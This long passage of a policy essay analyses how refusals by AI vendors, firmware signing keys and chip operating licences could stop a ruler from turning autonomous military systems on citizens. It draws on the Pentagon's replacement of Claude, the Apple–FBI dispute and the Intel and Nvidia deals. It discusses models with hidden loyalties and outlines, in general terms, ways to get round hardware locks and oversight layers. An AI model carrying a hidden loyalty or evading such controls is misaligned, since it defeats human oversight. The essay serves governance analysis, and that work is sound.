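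These are good arguments against letting vendors decide how a lawful government fights, but much weaker ones for leaving everything to the Pentagon. Thayer's institute told the D.C. Circuit that decisions about war must stay with officials accountable to "the President and the American people". In a self-coup, those officials would have to choose between the two. If the test is accountability to voters, Congress meets it as well as the president does, and the argument gives no reason to prefer the defense secretary to either.

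Michael's remarks do not fill the gap. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he said the Pentagon must be able to use software "for all lawful purposes, in an unconstrained way", and suggested that the free market and talks with industry could deal with any harms. But the free market supplied a replacement for Claude within hours.

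### Interchangeable models under a layer that the state owns

In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Peng Wei and Wesley Shu turn the case for state control into a design. They define decision sovereignty as the state's control over six things:

- which AI outputs may inform which actions
- which model gets each task
- when to upgrade a model or return to an older version
- what the system refuses to do
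- the records of what happened
- final approval of any action

In Wei and Shu's account, a company can limit the military's choices without malice, just by updating its product or changing its terms. Officers may also get used to what one company's model will and won't do, and start planning around it.

They propose using commercial models for analysis but never for decisions. Suppose an officer wants to know whether a convoy is carrying weapons. The system labels the images with their source and sends them to one or more models, which return their findings in a common format. State-owned software then checks the models' confidence levels and whether its own rules allow this use. A human reviews the result, and only an authorised official can turn it into an order. The system logs each step. If a vendor withdraws its model, the state's software sends the next request to another one or switches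 to a more limited mode that needs no outside model.

Wei and Shu propose that buyers test whether the mission can continue if one supplier changes its policy, withdraws its service or fails certification. In the terms used earlier, the aim is to make *R*, the time needed to replace a holder, shorter than *S*, the time the force can run without one. A system that passes gives no single vendor a veto, which is what they intend.

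The design is useful as a safeguard because no model output could trigger an attack by itself, so some people who might refuse would remain. The log would also make it harder to hide who gave an order. But because the design relies on human approval, it does not fit a force that fights without human operators. An army that adopted it and later removed the human approval to gain speed would lose most of the protection, while its vendors would still be replaceable.

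A bigger problem is that Wei and Shu treat "the state" as a single actor. A military institution that held all six kinds of control would satisfy their definition. A president who commands that institution could then rewrite what the system refuses to do, choose the most obedient model and appoint the officials who give final approval. Wei and Shu describe their argument as conceptual, and nobody has tested whether the design would work even for its intended purpose. Its layers could still be useful for dividing control, because the design doesn't require one institution to own them all.

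### More suppliers, weaker refusals

Davidson and colleagues recommend buying military AI from several providers, but this undermines another of their recommendations, contracts that let an AI company veto dangerous uses. Extra providers protect the country from hidden sabotage by one company, but they also let the ruler turn to another provider when one company refuses.

Suppose that each of three suppliers would refuse an unlawful order with probability 0.7, independently of the others. The ruler needs only one to comply, and the chance of that is:

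1 − 0.7^3 ≈ 66%

With a single supplier, the ruler's chance of success would be 30%. Adding two equally principled companies more than doubles it, and with six suppliers it reaches 88%.

The State Department had built its internal chatbot on several models. A source told FedScoop that the order to remove Claude showed this was the right approach, and it was right for a chatbot that drafts and translates documents.

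The suppliers could check one another, which would reduce the conflict. Each drone could carry models from three companies and use force only if two of the models agreed. The table compares this with the alternatives, using the same 70% chance that a supplier's model refuses an unlawful order. It also includes a 10% chance that any given model has a hidden loyalty and a 5% chance that any given model wrongly blocks a lawful mission.

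| Models that must agree | An unlawful order succeeds | Hidden loyalties can launch an attack | A lawful mission is wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only model | 30% | 10% | 5% |
| Any one of three | 66% | 27% | 0.01% |
| Two of three | 22% | 3% | 0.7% |
| All three | 3% | 0.1% | 14% |

Requiring two of three is better than a single supplier in every column. The numbers are invented, and they assume that the models fail independently, which is optimistic for models trained on much of the same data. Three models would also need more computing power on each drone. But it should still be true that several suppliers weaken a refusal only if the state may choose among their answers.

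The suppliers could also agree on common terms, so that the state could not switch to one with looser terms. OpenAI says that several other leading developers generally share its limits, and it asked the Pentagon to offer the same contract to all of them. If every supplier kept to the same terms, the ruler's chance would fall back to about 30%. But OpenAI signed within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, which does not suggest much solidarity, and antitrust law may restrict agreements between companies not to sell. A statute that imposed the same limits on every supplier would be more reliable.

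### A holder with a public mandate

Whoever controls the software that counts the models' votes can change the number of votes required from two of three to one of three. Wei and Shu's design would give the state this control, so it matters which part of the state holds it.

The natural reply to Thayer is to give the veto to a public institution instead of a vendor. The Pentagon could then replace any supplier, but the machines would not accept a new model or voting rule without the institution's approval. This answers the complaint about private vetoes, because elected representatives would have set the limits. Requiring approval only for operations inside the country, with an exception for repelling foreign attacks, could also keep the veto out of battle.

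Whether the institution should only guard the rule, or approve domestic operations as well, makes a large difference. Suppose the ruler has a 30% chance of capturing it. If it only guards the two-of-three rule, a ruler who fails to capture it can still try to win over two suppliers, and one who succeeds needs just one. The chance that an unlawful order succeeds is:

0.7 × 0.216 + 0.3 × 0.657 ≈ 35%

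That is slightly worse than relying on a single supplier. If the machines also need the institution's approval for any domestic operation, the ruler must capture it and find one compliant supplier:

0.3 × 0.657 ≈ 20%

This arrangement beats a single supplier as long as the ruler's chance of capturing the institution is below about 46%. An agency whose head the president can dismiss at will might not meet even that standard. The Atomic Energy Commission had a public mandate and a statute behind it, but it lost custody of the bombs because the president could order it to hand them over.

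Making the institution answer to Congress could be unconstitutional. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot give the job of executing a law to an official whom Congress can remove. An institution that approved military operations on Congress's behalf would be open to the same challenge. Giving the role to courts would be easier to defend legally, since judges already approve searches and wiretaps before the executive carries them out, and the president cannot dismiss them. A small panel of judges, with its own technical staff and someone always on duty, may be the most practical version in the United States. Europe would also need new law, because the EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. Constantin points out that a European developer that refused a military use could rely only on its contract.

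A public mandate also gives an institution the right to refuse but does not make it willing to. Lilienthal fought harder for civilian custody of the bomb than his successors did. Companies, unlike a panel of judges, face pressure from employees who can leave for a rival and customers who can cancel. That pressure is unreliable, but it may have helped get a limit on surveillance into OpenAI's contract in three days.

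Suppliers are therefore more useful for exposing a government's demands than for blocking them. Anthropic could not stop the Pentagon from replacing Claude, but its refusal made the demand public and gave two courts a reason to examine it. A law could require any supplier that refuses a domestic use, or discovers one it was not told about, to report it to the public holder at once, and bar the government from punishing the supplier for reporting it.

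## Firmware signing: Apple's refusal to sign software for the FBI

The Pentagon could replace Claude because its computers will run whatever model its officials install. A drone maker could instead build drones that run only software digitally signed with a particular key. Nobody could then load a new model, or remove a ban on firing at citizens, without the help of whoever holds that key. iPhones already work this way, and in 2016 Apple refused to write and sign software that would help the FBI get into a dead terrorist's phone.

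### How a device checks its software

Code signing uses a secret private key to make signatures and a linked public key to check them. The public key can't make signatures, so a manufacturer can safely put a copy in every device. To sign a program, the manufacturer computes the program's hash, a short string of characters that serves as a fingerprint, and uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature. The device computes the hash again and uses the public key to check that the signature matches. If anyone has changed even one character of the program, the hash will be different and the check will fail.

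An iPhone makes this check several times as it starts up, according to Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices*:

1. The main processor runs a small program in the Boot ROM, a memory that the factory writes when it makes the chip and that nobody can change afterwards. The Boot ROM also contains Apple's public key.
2. This program checks Apple's signature on the next one, iBoot, and runs iBoot only if the signature is valid.
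3. iBoot checks the kernel, the core of the operating system, in the same way and then starts it.
4. If a check fails, the phone stops starting up. The owner has to connect it to a computer and restore the factory settings.

None of this requires a connection to Apple. The phone checks every program before running it, except the first, which no update can alter. The holder of the private key can therefore permit or block every later change to the software, including changes the phone's owner wants.

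The signer can also treat devices differently. The Justice Department (2016) explained in its brief against Apple that the company's servers add a phone's unique number to the software before signing it, so the signature works only on that phone. With a similar system, a signer could approve an update for 20 drones and refuse it for the rest of the fleet. It could also refuse to sign old versions again, which would prevent the military from going back to any early version that had no ban on firing at citizens.

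However, the lock protects only chips that already exist. Whoever controls manufacturing can write a different public key into the next batch, and drones with those chips will accept software from the new signer and reject the old one's. A ruler who cannot get software signed for the existing fleet might order a new one. Replacing the fleet would take months or years, but a patient ruler could present it as a routine upgrade.

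### The order to write and sign new software

In December 2015 two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered an iPhone 5c that one of them, Syed Farook, had used for work. The FBI had a warrant, and Farook's employer, the county, owned the phone and agreed to the search. But the phone had a four-digit passcode and was set to erase its data after ten wrong guesses. With 10,000 possible passcodes, ten guesses gave the FBI a one in 1,000 chance of unlocking it. Without the limit, a computer making ten guesses a second could try every passcode in under 17 minutes.

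On 16 February 2016, Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym ordered Apple to provide software that would disable the erase function, let the FBI enter passcodes electronically and remove the delays between guesses. Documents listed by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse show that the government applied for the order the same day, so Pym issued it before hearing from Apple. She gave the company five days to object.

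The order relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate in aid of their respective jurisdictions". In 1977 the Supreme Court held that courts could use the Act to make a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled. The Justice Department argued that that ruling required the court to consider three questions, and that all three favoured the government.

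| Question | The government's answer | Apple's answer |
|---|---|---|
| How close is the company to the case? | Apple built the lock and controls what software the phone will run | Apple only made and sold the phone |
| How heavy is the burden? | At most ten of Apple's 100,000 employees for four weeks, and the government would pay | Six to ten engineers for two to four weeks, and many more orders to follow |
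| Is the company's help necessary? | Only Apple can sign software for the phone | The government had not tried everything, including help from its own agencies |

Apple's estimate of the work, summarised in MacRumors' *Apple Files Official Motion to Vacate Court Order* (2016), included documentation and testing as well as new code. It comes to between 12 and 40 weeks of one engineer's time, which is not much for one of the richest companies in the world. Apple's better argument was that it might need a permanent "hacking" department to deal with later orders.

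Apple's legal arguments were stronger. In its reply to the government, Apple (2016) argued that no traditional court order had ever made an outsider write new software for investigators. It compared Pym's order to forcing someone to carry out a contract for personal services, which courts generally refuse to do. It cited CALEA, a 1994 law that bars the police from dictating the design of communications equipment. Even telephone companies, which have more duties under CALEA, do not have to decrypt messages if they lack the means. Apple also argued that making it write code would violate the First Amendment by forcing it to speak.

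Apple's most persuasive objection was that the government's theory had no obvious limit. If a court can order any help that a search requires, it might make Apple write software that tracks a phone's owner or turns on the microphone. Apple asked whether a court could also make a drug company produce drugs for lethal injections, and complained that the government had not answered.

The Justice Department replied that courts had ordered companies to write code before. In 1980 a federal appeals court upheld an order requiring a telephone company to program 12 computers to trace calls. The department also pointed out that the new software would run only on Farook's phone, because changing the phone's identifying number in the code would invalidate the signature. This was a good answer to the fear that criminals would steal the software and use it on other phones, but courts could still order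 Apple to write more software like it. The FBI's director, James Comey, had told Congress that the broader question went "far beyond phones".

On 29 February another magistrate judge, James Orenstein, ruled for Apple in a drug case in New York. He held that the All Writs Act did not let a court force Apple to help unlock a phone, and that the government's reading of the Act would produce "impermissibly absurd results". The government asked a higher judge to reverse him but dropped the request in April, after someone gave it the passcode.

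The California case ended even sooner. On 21 March, the day before the hearing, the government asked for a delay because a third party had shown it another possible way in. A week later it said that the FBI had unlocked the phone, and it withdrew its request for Apple's help. Comey later indicated that the method had cost more than $1.3 million. It worked only on the iPhone 5c and older models, and the phone reportedly contained nothing about the plot.

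Apple had resisted the order for 41 days. It did not have to sign anything, but it won no ruling that would protect the next company. Pym never decided whether to enforce her order, and Orenstein's decision does not bind other courts, so the two cases left open whether an American court can compel a company to sign software.

The Justice Department also raised the possibility of taking Apple's private key. It wrote in a footnote that the FBI could change the phone's software itself if it had the key and Apple's source code. The department had not asked for them because it thought Apple would like this even less. It cited a 2014 case in which an appeals court upheld penalties against the email provider Lavabit for failing to hand over an encryption key as ordered. That case is a weak precedent because Lavabit raised its main objections too late for the court to consider them.

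Losing the key would be much worse for a signer than having to sign one program. Apple could have limited the FBI's software to one phone, but a government with the key could sign anything for any iPhone without telling Apple.

### Secret orders in Britain

Apple could fight the FBI in public, but British law forbids it to mention orders it has spent almost two years contesting. Those orders concern encrypted backups, not signed software, but a government could impose similar secrecy on the holder of a signing key.

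Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the home secretary can give a company a technical capability notice. Keenan and Basri (2026), in *The Ticker Tape*, explain that the notice requires the company to maintain the ability to help with later warrants, which can include removing encryption the company has applied. The notice does not itself authorise surveillance. The company must not reveal the notice without permission. It can ask for a review and then appeal to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears national security cases.

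In February 2025 the press reported that Britain had ordered Apple to create a way to provide access to any user's backups worldwide, including those protected by Advanced Data Protection. This optional feature keeps the encryption keys on users' devices, so Apple cannot read the backups even with a warrant. Apple withdrew the feature in Britain that month and challenged the order.

| Date | What happened |
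|---|---|
| April 2025 | The tribunal refuses to keep the existence of Apple's case secret |
| August 2025 | The US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announces that Britain has agreed to drop its demand |
| September 2025 | Britain issues a new order, according to a newspaper report in October |
| July 2026 | Apple brings a second case, the tribunal having dismissed the first after a "change of circumstances" |
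| 19 November 2026 | The tribunal confirms that Apple has received a notice |
| First half of 2027 | The tribunal expects to hear whether the notice is lawful |

*UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) reports that Apple's withdrawal of the feature seems to have been a way of complying, at least for British users, although it looks like defiance. People in Britain who had not already turned on the feature still cannot get it. Apple said on its support page on 21 November that users elsewhere could (*UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice*, 2026). Apple therefore kept its promise not to build a way into the feature, but the British government still gained, because Apple can open more backups.

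A drone's signer could not compromise in that way, because withdrawing the ban on firing at citizens would give the ruler everything he wanted. The signer would have to refuse outright, and a secrecy rule would prevent it from warning anyone that it was under pressure.

Secrecy also kept the matter from legislators. Two members of Congress told the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the American vice president and attorney general but had barred it from discussing the details with Congress, according to the judgment by Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026). Britain's security minister refused to tell Parliament whether any notice existed.

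The secrecy failed mainly because of leaks and because the American government took Apple's side. Keenan and Basri think Britain withdrew or changed the first notice under American pressure. An American signer resisting its own president could not count on similar help from a foreign government.

### A military customer

If a fleet's software already blocks firing at citizens, a signer's refusal to change it takes effect immediately. A refusal of 41 days, the length of Apple's, would last longer than many coups.

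But a ruler could look for a way round the lock before anyone knew that he wanted one. The FBI had a single phone and had to avoid erasing it, whereas an air force has plenty of drones to experiment on. One flaw would also work on every drone of the same type. If finding it cost $1.3 million, as with the iPhone, the price for a fleet of 1,000 would be $1,300 per drone. A flaw in the Boot ROM would be especially useful to the ruler, because the manufacturer cannot correct it in chips that it has already made. (Whether someone could get past the lock by physically tampering with the chip is a separate technical question.)

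The signer also could not use some of Apple's arguments. Apple estimated the work of writing software, but the military could write its own and ask only for a signature, which might take a few minutes. CALEA would not help either, since it covers communications companies. Apple's argument about forced speech might still apply, because signing the software is a way of stating that the signer has approved it.

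The All Writs Act, however, would be of little use to a president who wanted to reprogram an army. The Justice Department itself stressed that courts can use the Act only to support a case they already have the power to decide. The FBI had a warrant for Farook's phone, but a president planning a coup may have nothing comparable. He would be more likely to claim emergency powers or the power to direct production.

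The simplest way to get round a private signer is to make sure it doesn't hold the only signing key. San Bernardino County owned Farook's phone and wanted the FBI to open it, but like any other iPhone buyer, it had no chance to negotiate for the key. An air force buying hundreds of drones can make the key a condition of the contract, or tell the manufacturer to put the air force's own public key in the chips. It has legitimate reasons to do so, since the manufacturer might go bankrupt or take too long to sign an urgent fix. If one drone maker refuses, a competitor will probably agree.

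A private signer would therefore need a law that bars the military from buying armed drones that accept the military's signature alone. The law would also have to let urgent fixes through, which would be easier if separate parts of the drone used separate keys. An iPhone's security processor already checks its own software separately from the main processor in a similar way. In a drone, the manufacturer could sign flight and navigation software as it does now, while a separate chip controlling the weapons would accept only software approved by an independent signer. The software fix that got the General Atomics prototypes flying again in 2026 would probably not have needed the independent signer.

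A public log could make it harder for a ruler to use secret orders to the signer. The signer would publish the hash of every program it signed, and the weapons chip would reject any program whose hash was not in the log. Outsiders could not read the program, but they would see that the signer had approved something unexpected. The ruler could still order the signer to cooperate, but this would leave a public trace. Someone independent would have to run the log, because a ruler who controlled it could show the drones a false copy.

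### A company, a court or a legislature

The British government defended its notice by saying that decisions about public safety should rest with elected governments and independent judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies". This argument resembles Thayer's objection to a vendor's veto and is a good reason to consider a public signer.

| Signer | What would help it refuse | How a ruler could get round it |
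|---|---|---|
| A private company | Its own lawyers and money, constitutional rights, and customers who want it to refuse | Demand the key in the contract, or buy from a rival |
| A body supervised by a court | Judges whom the president cannot dismiss | Give the judges a secret and one-sided account of an emergency |
| A body answering to the legislature | Elected members, who can hold hearings and change the law | Rely on a loyal majority, or withhold information |

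Apple was unusually well placed to refuse, compared with other private signers. It sells phones to the public and advertises their security, so refusing the FBI may have been good for business. A drone maker's main customer is the military, and the people its drones might attack are not its customers. It would also have much less revenue than Apple to pay for a long court case. It might still refuse on principle, but its commercial interests would favour signing.

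Judges are more independent than such a company, but they often defer to the government on national security. In April 2025 the British tribunal said it was "bound to accept" the home secretary's view of what would damage national security unless that view was irrational or legally flawed, according to the Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026). By November 2026 the tribunal was more sceptical and rejected the government's argument for secrecy. The government said it had investigated the apparent leaks to the press and found no official source, but it gave no details and produced no assessment showing that the disclosures of April 2025 had done any harm.

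The decision was encouraging, but it came 21 months after the first press report. The judges remarked that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew about the order (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*). Pym, by contrast, issued her order against Apple on the day the government asked for it. Courts can evidently act fast when they hear only one side, which would help a ruler who wanted an order quickly.

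A court-supervised signer should therefore always hear from an opponent. The British tribunal offers a useful model. It held part of the September 2026 hearing without Apple or the campaign groups that had brought a related case, but its own counsel, Jason Beer, stayed and argued on their behalf. A similar lawyer, cleared to see secret evidence, could be on call to argue against any change to the weapons chip's software. The signer would sign nothing until the judges had heard from that lawyer. Delay would then work against the ruler, because the drones' ban on firing at citizens would stay in force in the meantime.

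A legislature has the best claim to decide what the drones may do, but it is less suited to approving individual updates. In the United States, *Bowsher v. Synar* might prevent Congress from controlling the signer directly. In a parliamentary system such as Britain's, the government usually has a majority, so a signer that answers to the legislature may in practice answer to the prime minister. Legislators can also leave difficult questions unanswered. Apple and Comey both thought the iPhone dispute was too big for a court to settle, but Congress had passed no law to resolve it by the time the case ended.

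The legislature could instead set the rules and let a court-supervised body apply them. A statute could forbid anyone to sign software that removes the ban on firing at citizens, so a ruler would need a new law, not just a sympathetic judge. It could also require the signer to tell a cross-party committee about every request to change the weapons software, including secret ones. A ban on disclosure like Britain's would make this impossible, so the duty to report would have to override any secrecy order.

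The manufacturer and a court should each hold a signing key, and the weapons chip should require both signatures. A ruler would then have to overcome both the company and the court. The statute should also apply this requirement to new drones built at the factory. Otherwise the ruler could leave the old drones locked and order new ones that accept only his signature.

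## Chip supply: operating licences and the government's hold on chipmakers

A ruler who orders new drones that accept only his signature still needs a chipmaker to supply their processors. If the chipmaker refuses, it can stop him from enlarging the force, but the drones he already has will keep flying. An operating licence would let its issuer stop those drones too, because their chips would work only as long as the issuer kept renewing the licence.

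### A supply cut-off and a lapsed licence

Suppose a force has 10,000 processors that each last five years, and their ages are evenly spread. About 2,000 wear out each year, so if the supplier stops deliveries, 8,000 still work a year later. Now suppose each processor also needs a 30-day licence to run, and the renewal dates are evenly spread. If the issuer stops renewing licences, half the processors will have stopped after 15 days and all after 30.

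In both cases, the share still working after time *t* is 1 − *t*/*L*, where *L* is the life of the chip or of the licence. A chip's five-year life is about 61 times as long as a 30-day licence, so the force stops about 61 times as fast when licences expire as when chips fail.

| Time since the refusal | Working, if only supply ends | Working, with 30-day licences | Working, with two-day licences |
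|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 9,995 | 9,667 | 5,000 |
| 15 days | 9,918 | 5,000 | 0 |
| 30 days | 9,836 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 year | 8,000 | 0 | 0 |

Even these figures overstate the supplier's power. A state with 2,000 spare processors would lose nothing for the first year, and it could keep using old chips until they failed. A war would use up machines faster, but a ruler using them against crowds would not lose many.

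The 30-day licence is also too slow to stop a coup that is over in a day, because 97% of the force would still be working at the end of it. Staggered renewals keep the ruler from timing the coup for just after the whole force has renewed, but he could still use the 1,000 processors with the newest licences, which would have at least 27 days left.

### How an operating licence works

O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe three components: the licence, a meter that tracks how much the chip is used, and a throttle that slows or stops it. They work together like this:

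1. The issuer writes a licence for a certain amount of computing, adds the chip's identification number and a serial number, and signs it with a private key.
2. The chip checks the signature against a public key in memory that nobody can modify. It rejects a licence meant for another chip, or one whose serial number shows that it is out of date.
3. The meter counts down as the chip works.
4. When the allowance runs out, the throttle stops the chip or slows it down until a new licence arrives.

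The meter could count hours, energy, calculations or clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. Clock cycles are easy to track and relatively hard to tamper with. They are a good measure in a data centre, where chips run almost constantly, but a drone spends most of its time parked. If it flies two hours a day, an allowance of 720 hours, or 30 days of continuous use, will last nearly a year. A ruler could also ground his most loyal units for a few months to save up their allowance. A drone's licence should therefore expire on a calendar date, which requires a clock that keeps running when the drone is off and that the army cannot set back.

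In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) avoids the saving problem in another way. His design resets the allowance to zero whenever the chip loses power. To get a new allowance, the chip generates a long random number, sends it to the issuer, and accepts only a licence signed for that number. Nobody can reuse an old licence, because the chip will almost certainly never generate the same number again.

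A data-centre chip would need a new licence after each restart, which would be a minor inconvenience. A drone would need one before every flight, unless its crew kept the processor powered between flights. This would give the issuer a strong veto, since any drone that shut down after landing would need the issuer's consent to take off again. Those drones also could not take off to meet an air raid while the issuer was out of contact.

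Petrie would also make the switch difficult to remove by building thousands of small "security blocks" into each chip. Each block would check for a licence and control a minor but essential operation, such as addition or the routing of data. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the operations they control. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100 data-centre chip.

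An expiring licence has a clear advantage over the remote off-switch that Davidson and colleagues suggest, because a ruler could jam the off-switch's signal. A licensed chip stops if it receives no renewal, so jamming would only stop the ruler's own force.

### Data-centre chips and chips in weapons

Some of this technology is already in use. iPhones and many computers check the signature on their firmware before starting, and Intel On Demand sells customers licences to unlock certain functions of their processors. But unlocking an extra function is very different from disabling a whole chip against its owner's will. Petrie's off-switch exists only as a design, and its size is estimated from published circuits. O'Gara and colleagues call research on licences for AI chips "nascent" and leave open whether existing security features would withstand an attack by the chips' owners.

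New hardware also takes years to design and manufacture, and the old chips stay in use until they wear out. If the example force began buying licensed processors tomorrow, only 4,000 of its 10,000 processors would have the switch after two years, and a ruler could still use the other 6,000.

Both papers are about AI accelerators, the large processors in data centres. A drone may use a much smaller chip. If 0.5% of its transistors were used for security blocks, a processor with one billion transistors would have room for 125 blocks instead of 10,000. Its circuits might also be easier to alter. Petrie relies partly on the most advanced chips having features too small for most focused ion beams, which can edit a finished chip. A weapon with an older type of chip would not have this protection.

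Petrie also has a different attacker in mind, a secret private project with a budget of about $1 billion, and his main aim is to stop it from unlocking 10,000 chips or more. He treats stopping a state that openly attacks chips in its own possession as a more ambitious goal. A ruler in the middle of a coup is in that state's position, and may need only a few dozen drones. Unlocking 60 chips one at a time might be practical even if unlocking 10,000 is not.

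He might also replace the processors with ordinary ones. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from 2023 of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for use in data centres, which suggests that a determined buyer can adapt chips made for other uses. One defence is component pairing, in which the parts of a device compare identification numbers and do not work with parts they don't recognise. In a drone, the weapons chip could reject commands from a processor it was not paired with, but the weapons chip would then need protection too.

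For now, licences look better suited to data centres than to weapons. They could still restrain an automated force that depends on a data centre to plan missions or coordinate drones, but they would do little to restrain a drone that carries all the computing it needs on board.

### What a lapse would cost in wartime

The table above also applies if an enemy cuts the army off from the licence issuer. With 30-day licences, half of the force would be useless after 15 days, even if the enemy had not fired at it. The issuer would therefore be one of the most valuable targets in the country.

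Petrie considers three kinds of attack on the licensing system. An enemy who destroys every copy of the key permanently disables the chips once their licences run out. A thief who copies the key can sign unlimited licences. An enemy can also leave the key alone and cut communications. There are sensible defences against each, but several of them make life easier for a ruler:

- Backup keys in several places protect against a missile strike, but give the ruler more places to seize one.
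- Licences that last several days give the army time to restore contact or send licences by courier, but they give the ruler the same number of days.
- Separate keys for separate batches of chips limit the damage from one theft. If the force had ten keys, though, stealing one would still unlock 1,000 drones.

Requiring several parties to sign, as in the schemes for approving chip rules, makes theft harder but blocking a renewal easier. If four of five key-holders must sign, a ruler has to win over four, but a foreign enemy can block a renewal by eliminating two.

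An army that faces a serious enemy will probably refuse to put short licences on its front-line weapons, and it would be right to refuse. Short licences are easier to justify on machines stationed at home, because a courier could usually bring a renewal to a base within a day. A ruler could bring unlicensed machines back from the front, but moving them would take time and people might notice.

### A few companies, many of them abroad

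Chipmaking is so concentrated that the state would struggle to replace a supplier that refused. O'Gara and colleagues point to TSMC in manufacturing, Nvidia in design, and the Dutch firm ASML, one of the few makers of the necessary equipment. This concentration should make a refusal more effective than Anthropic's was, but it also means a ruler has only a few boards to win over. Design may be becoming less concentrated, since Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI all have their own chip projects, but companies that design chips still have to find someone to make them.

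Intel was the world's largest chip manufacturer for more than two decades but had lost that position to TSMC by 2017, according to *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (Paisner, 2026), a lawsuit by an Intel shareholder. TSMC is a foundry, which means it makes chips that other companies design, while Intel long insisted on making only its own.

An American president cannot simply send soldiers to TSMC's factories in Taiwan. But Taiwan relies on American support against China, so its government would have a strong reason to allow an American order for chips, whatever their purpose. China could also interrupt the supply by blockading or invading the island for reasons unrelated to protecting the American constitution.

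The United States has tried to reduce this dependence. The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided more than $52 billion for domestic chipmaking, and TSMC has promised to invest $165 billion in American manufacturing. These investments are reasonable protection against China, but they also subject more of the industry to an American president's authority, including any authority to make factories fill military orders first.

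### The government's stake in Intel

Intel became the largest beneficiary of the CHIPS Act. In November 2024 the Commerce Department agreed to give it up to $7.8 billion as it built and modernised factories, and the next month Intel's finance chief called the agreement "ironclad". But in March 2025 the new administration paused the unpaid grants to renegotiate them, according to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026).

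On 7 August 2025 President Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign because of his ties to China. The two men met in the Oval Office on 11 August. About a week later David Shapiro, a lawyer at the Commerce Department, offered to release $8.9 billion in grants that Intel had already won, in return for about a tenth of the company.

Shapiro told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", according to Intel's notes of the call. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) describes these notes and other court documents that WIRED obtained. Shapiro accepted that the board could say no, but warned of consequences he could not predict. He also suggested that the administration's goodwill could help Intel, for example in its dealings with customers. The board's minutes record that the proposed terms were "not, in their current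 form, attractive to the company". The directors approved the deal two days later, on 22 August.

Paisner calls this extortion and argues that no law lets the government acquire Intel's shares. Intel's lawyers reply that the board negotiated and won better terms, including immediate release of the grants. The Justice Department argues that the CHIPS Act expressly allows the arrangement. A court is due to hear the case on 10 December 2026.

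Whoever wins, the government's power over Intel came from the grants it was withholding and the president's public attack on Tan. It used that power to acquire these shares, and owned none of them when it applied the pressure.

The shares carry few rights. Intel announced that the government's 9.9% stake would be passive, with no board seat or special right to information. The shares do carry votes, although Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said beforehand that they would not, as Fortune (2025) reported. Under the terms in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 22 August, the Commerce Department must normally vote as the board recommends. It may vote as it likes on proposals that would break the agreement, or that would end or seriously damage Intel's relationship with the government.

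That exception could cover a shareholder proposal to stop selling chips to the military. But the government would have less than a tenth of the votes, and Intel's managers and directors, not its shareholders, would normally decide whether to refuse an order.

The deal even removed some of the government's earlier controls. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 27 August, the department gave up its construction milestones, its claim to part of the cash from successful projects, and most of its other conditions. It kept limits on expansion in certain foreign countries and on research with certain foreign partners. If Intel breaks these, it may have to repay some or all of the grants.

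Two financial terms give the government more leverage than its votes do. The government was to pay about $3.2 billion of the money later, for Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for defence and intelligence. Intel put 158.7 million shares in escrow against those payments. If the government never makes the payments, whatever the reason, it still gets half of the shares.

The other term is a five-year warrant that lets the government buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each if Intel's stake in its foundry business falls below 51%. At Intel's late November 2026 share price of $57.40, the government would pay about $9 billion less than the shares were worth. This gives Intel a strong reason to keep design and manufacturing in one company, whereas Davidson and colleagues would encourage separate firms along the supply chain.

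### Nvidia's exports and its chief executive

In August 2025 Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from certain chip sales to China in exchange for export licences. The deal involved no shares. The Deccan Herald reported that the Commerce Department did not answer questions about how it would collect the money or where the money would go. Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser at the research organisation RAND, said that chip companies no longer knew when they might be pressured to change their business plans.

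The government's leverage over Nvidia comes from the export licence, because a company with billions of dollars of foreign sales awaiting approval has a reason to avoid a quarrel with the president over other matters. A share of revenue does not let the government tell Nvidia what to make or whom to supply at home.

Jensen Huang, who co-founded Nvidia and had led it for 33 years, resigned on 12 November 2026 after reports of several affairs, including one with a woman whom American intelligence agencies suspected of spying for China. On 17 November the board said it did not intend to reinstate him. Six days later it voted unanimously to do so, according to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026).

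Trump had publicly urged the board to take Huang back. Afterwards he said that he had been "represented" at the board and had "convinced them". The directors explained their decision by saying that they had met Huang several times and that input from senior levels of the government had left them confident he posed no security risk.

It is hard to know how much difference Trump made. Nvidia's shares had fallen sharply after the resignation, and Trump said the fall made the directors much easier to persuade, so they might have changed their minds without him. He also had a political reason to claim that he arranged the return.

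Still, the security assurance mattered. Trump said that the directors had asked for it, as Gioino (2026), in *'Totally involved'*, reports. A board would find it very difficult to appoint a chief executive whom the government called a threat to national security, particularly at a company that needs export licences. The government therefore has something close to an informal veto over who runs Nvidia, and it needs no shares to use it. (Trump personally held between $12.5 million and $58 million of Nvidia stock at the end of 2025. The White House says that outside advisers manage his investments without his direction.)

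| | What the government formally received | What it did not receive | Where its leverage came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, August 2025 | 9.9% of the shares, which it must usually vote with the board, and a conditional warrant | A board seat or special access to information | Withheld grants and the attack on Tan |
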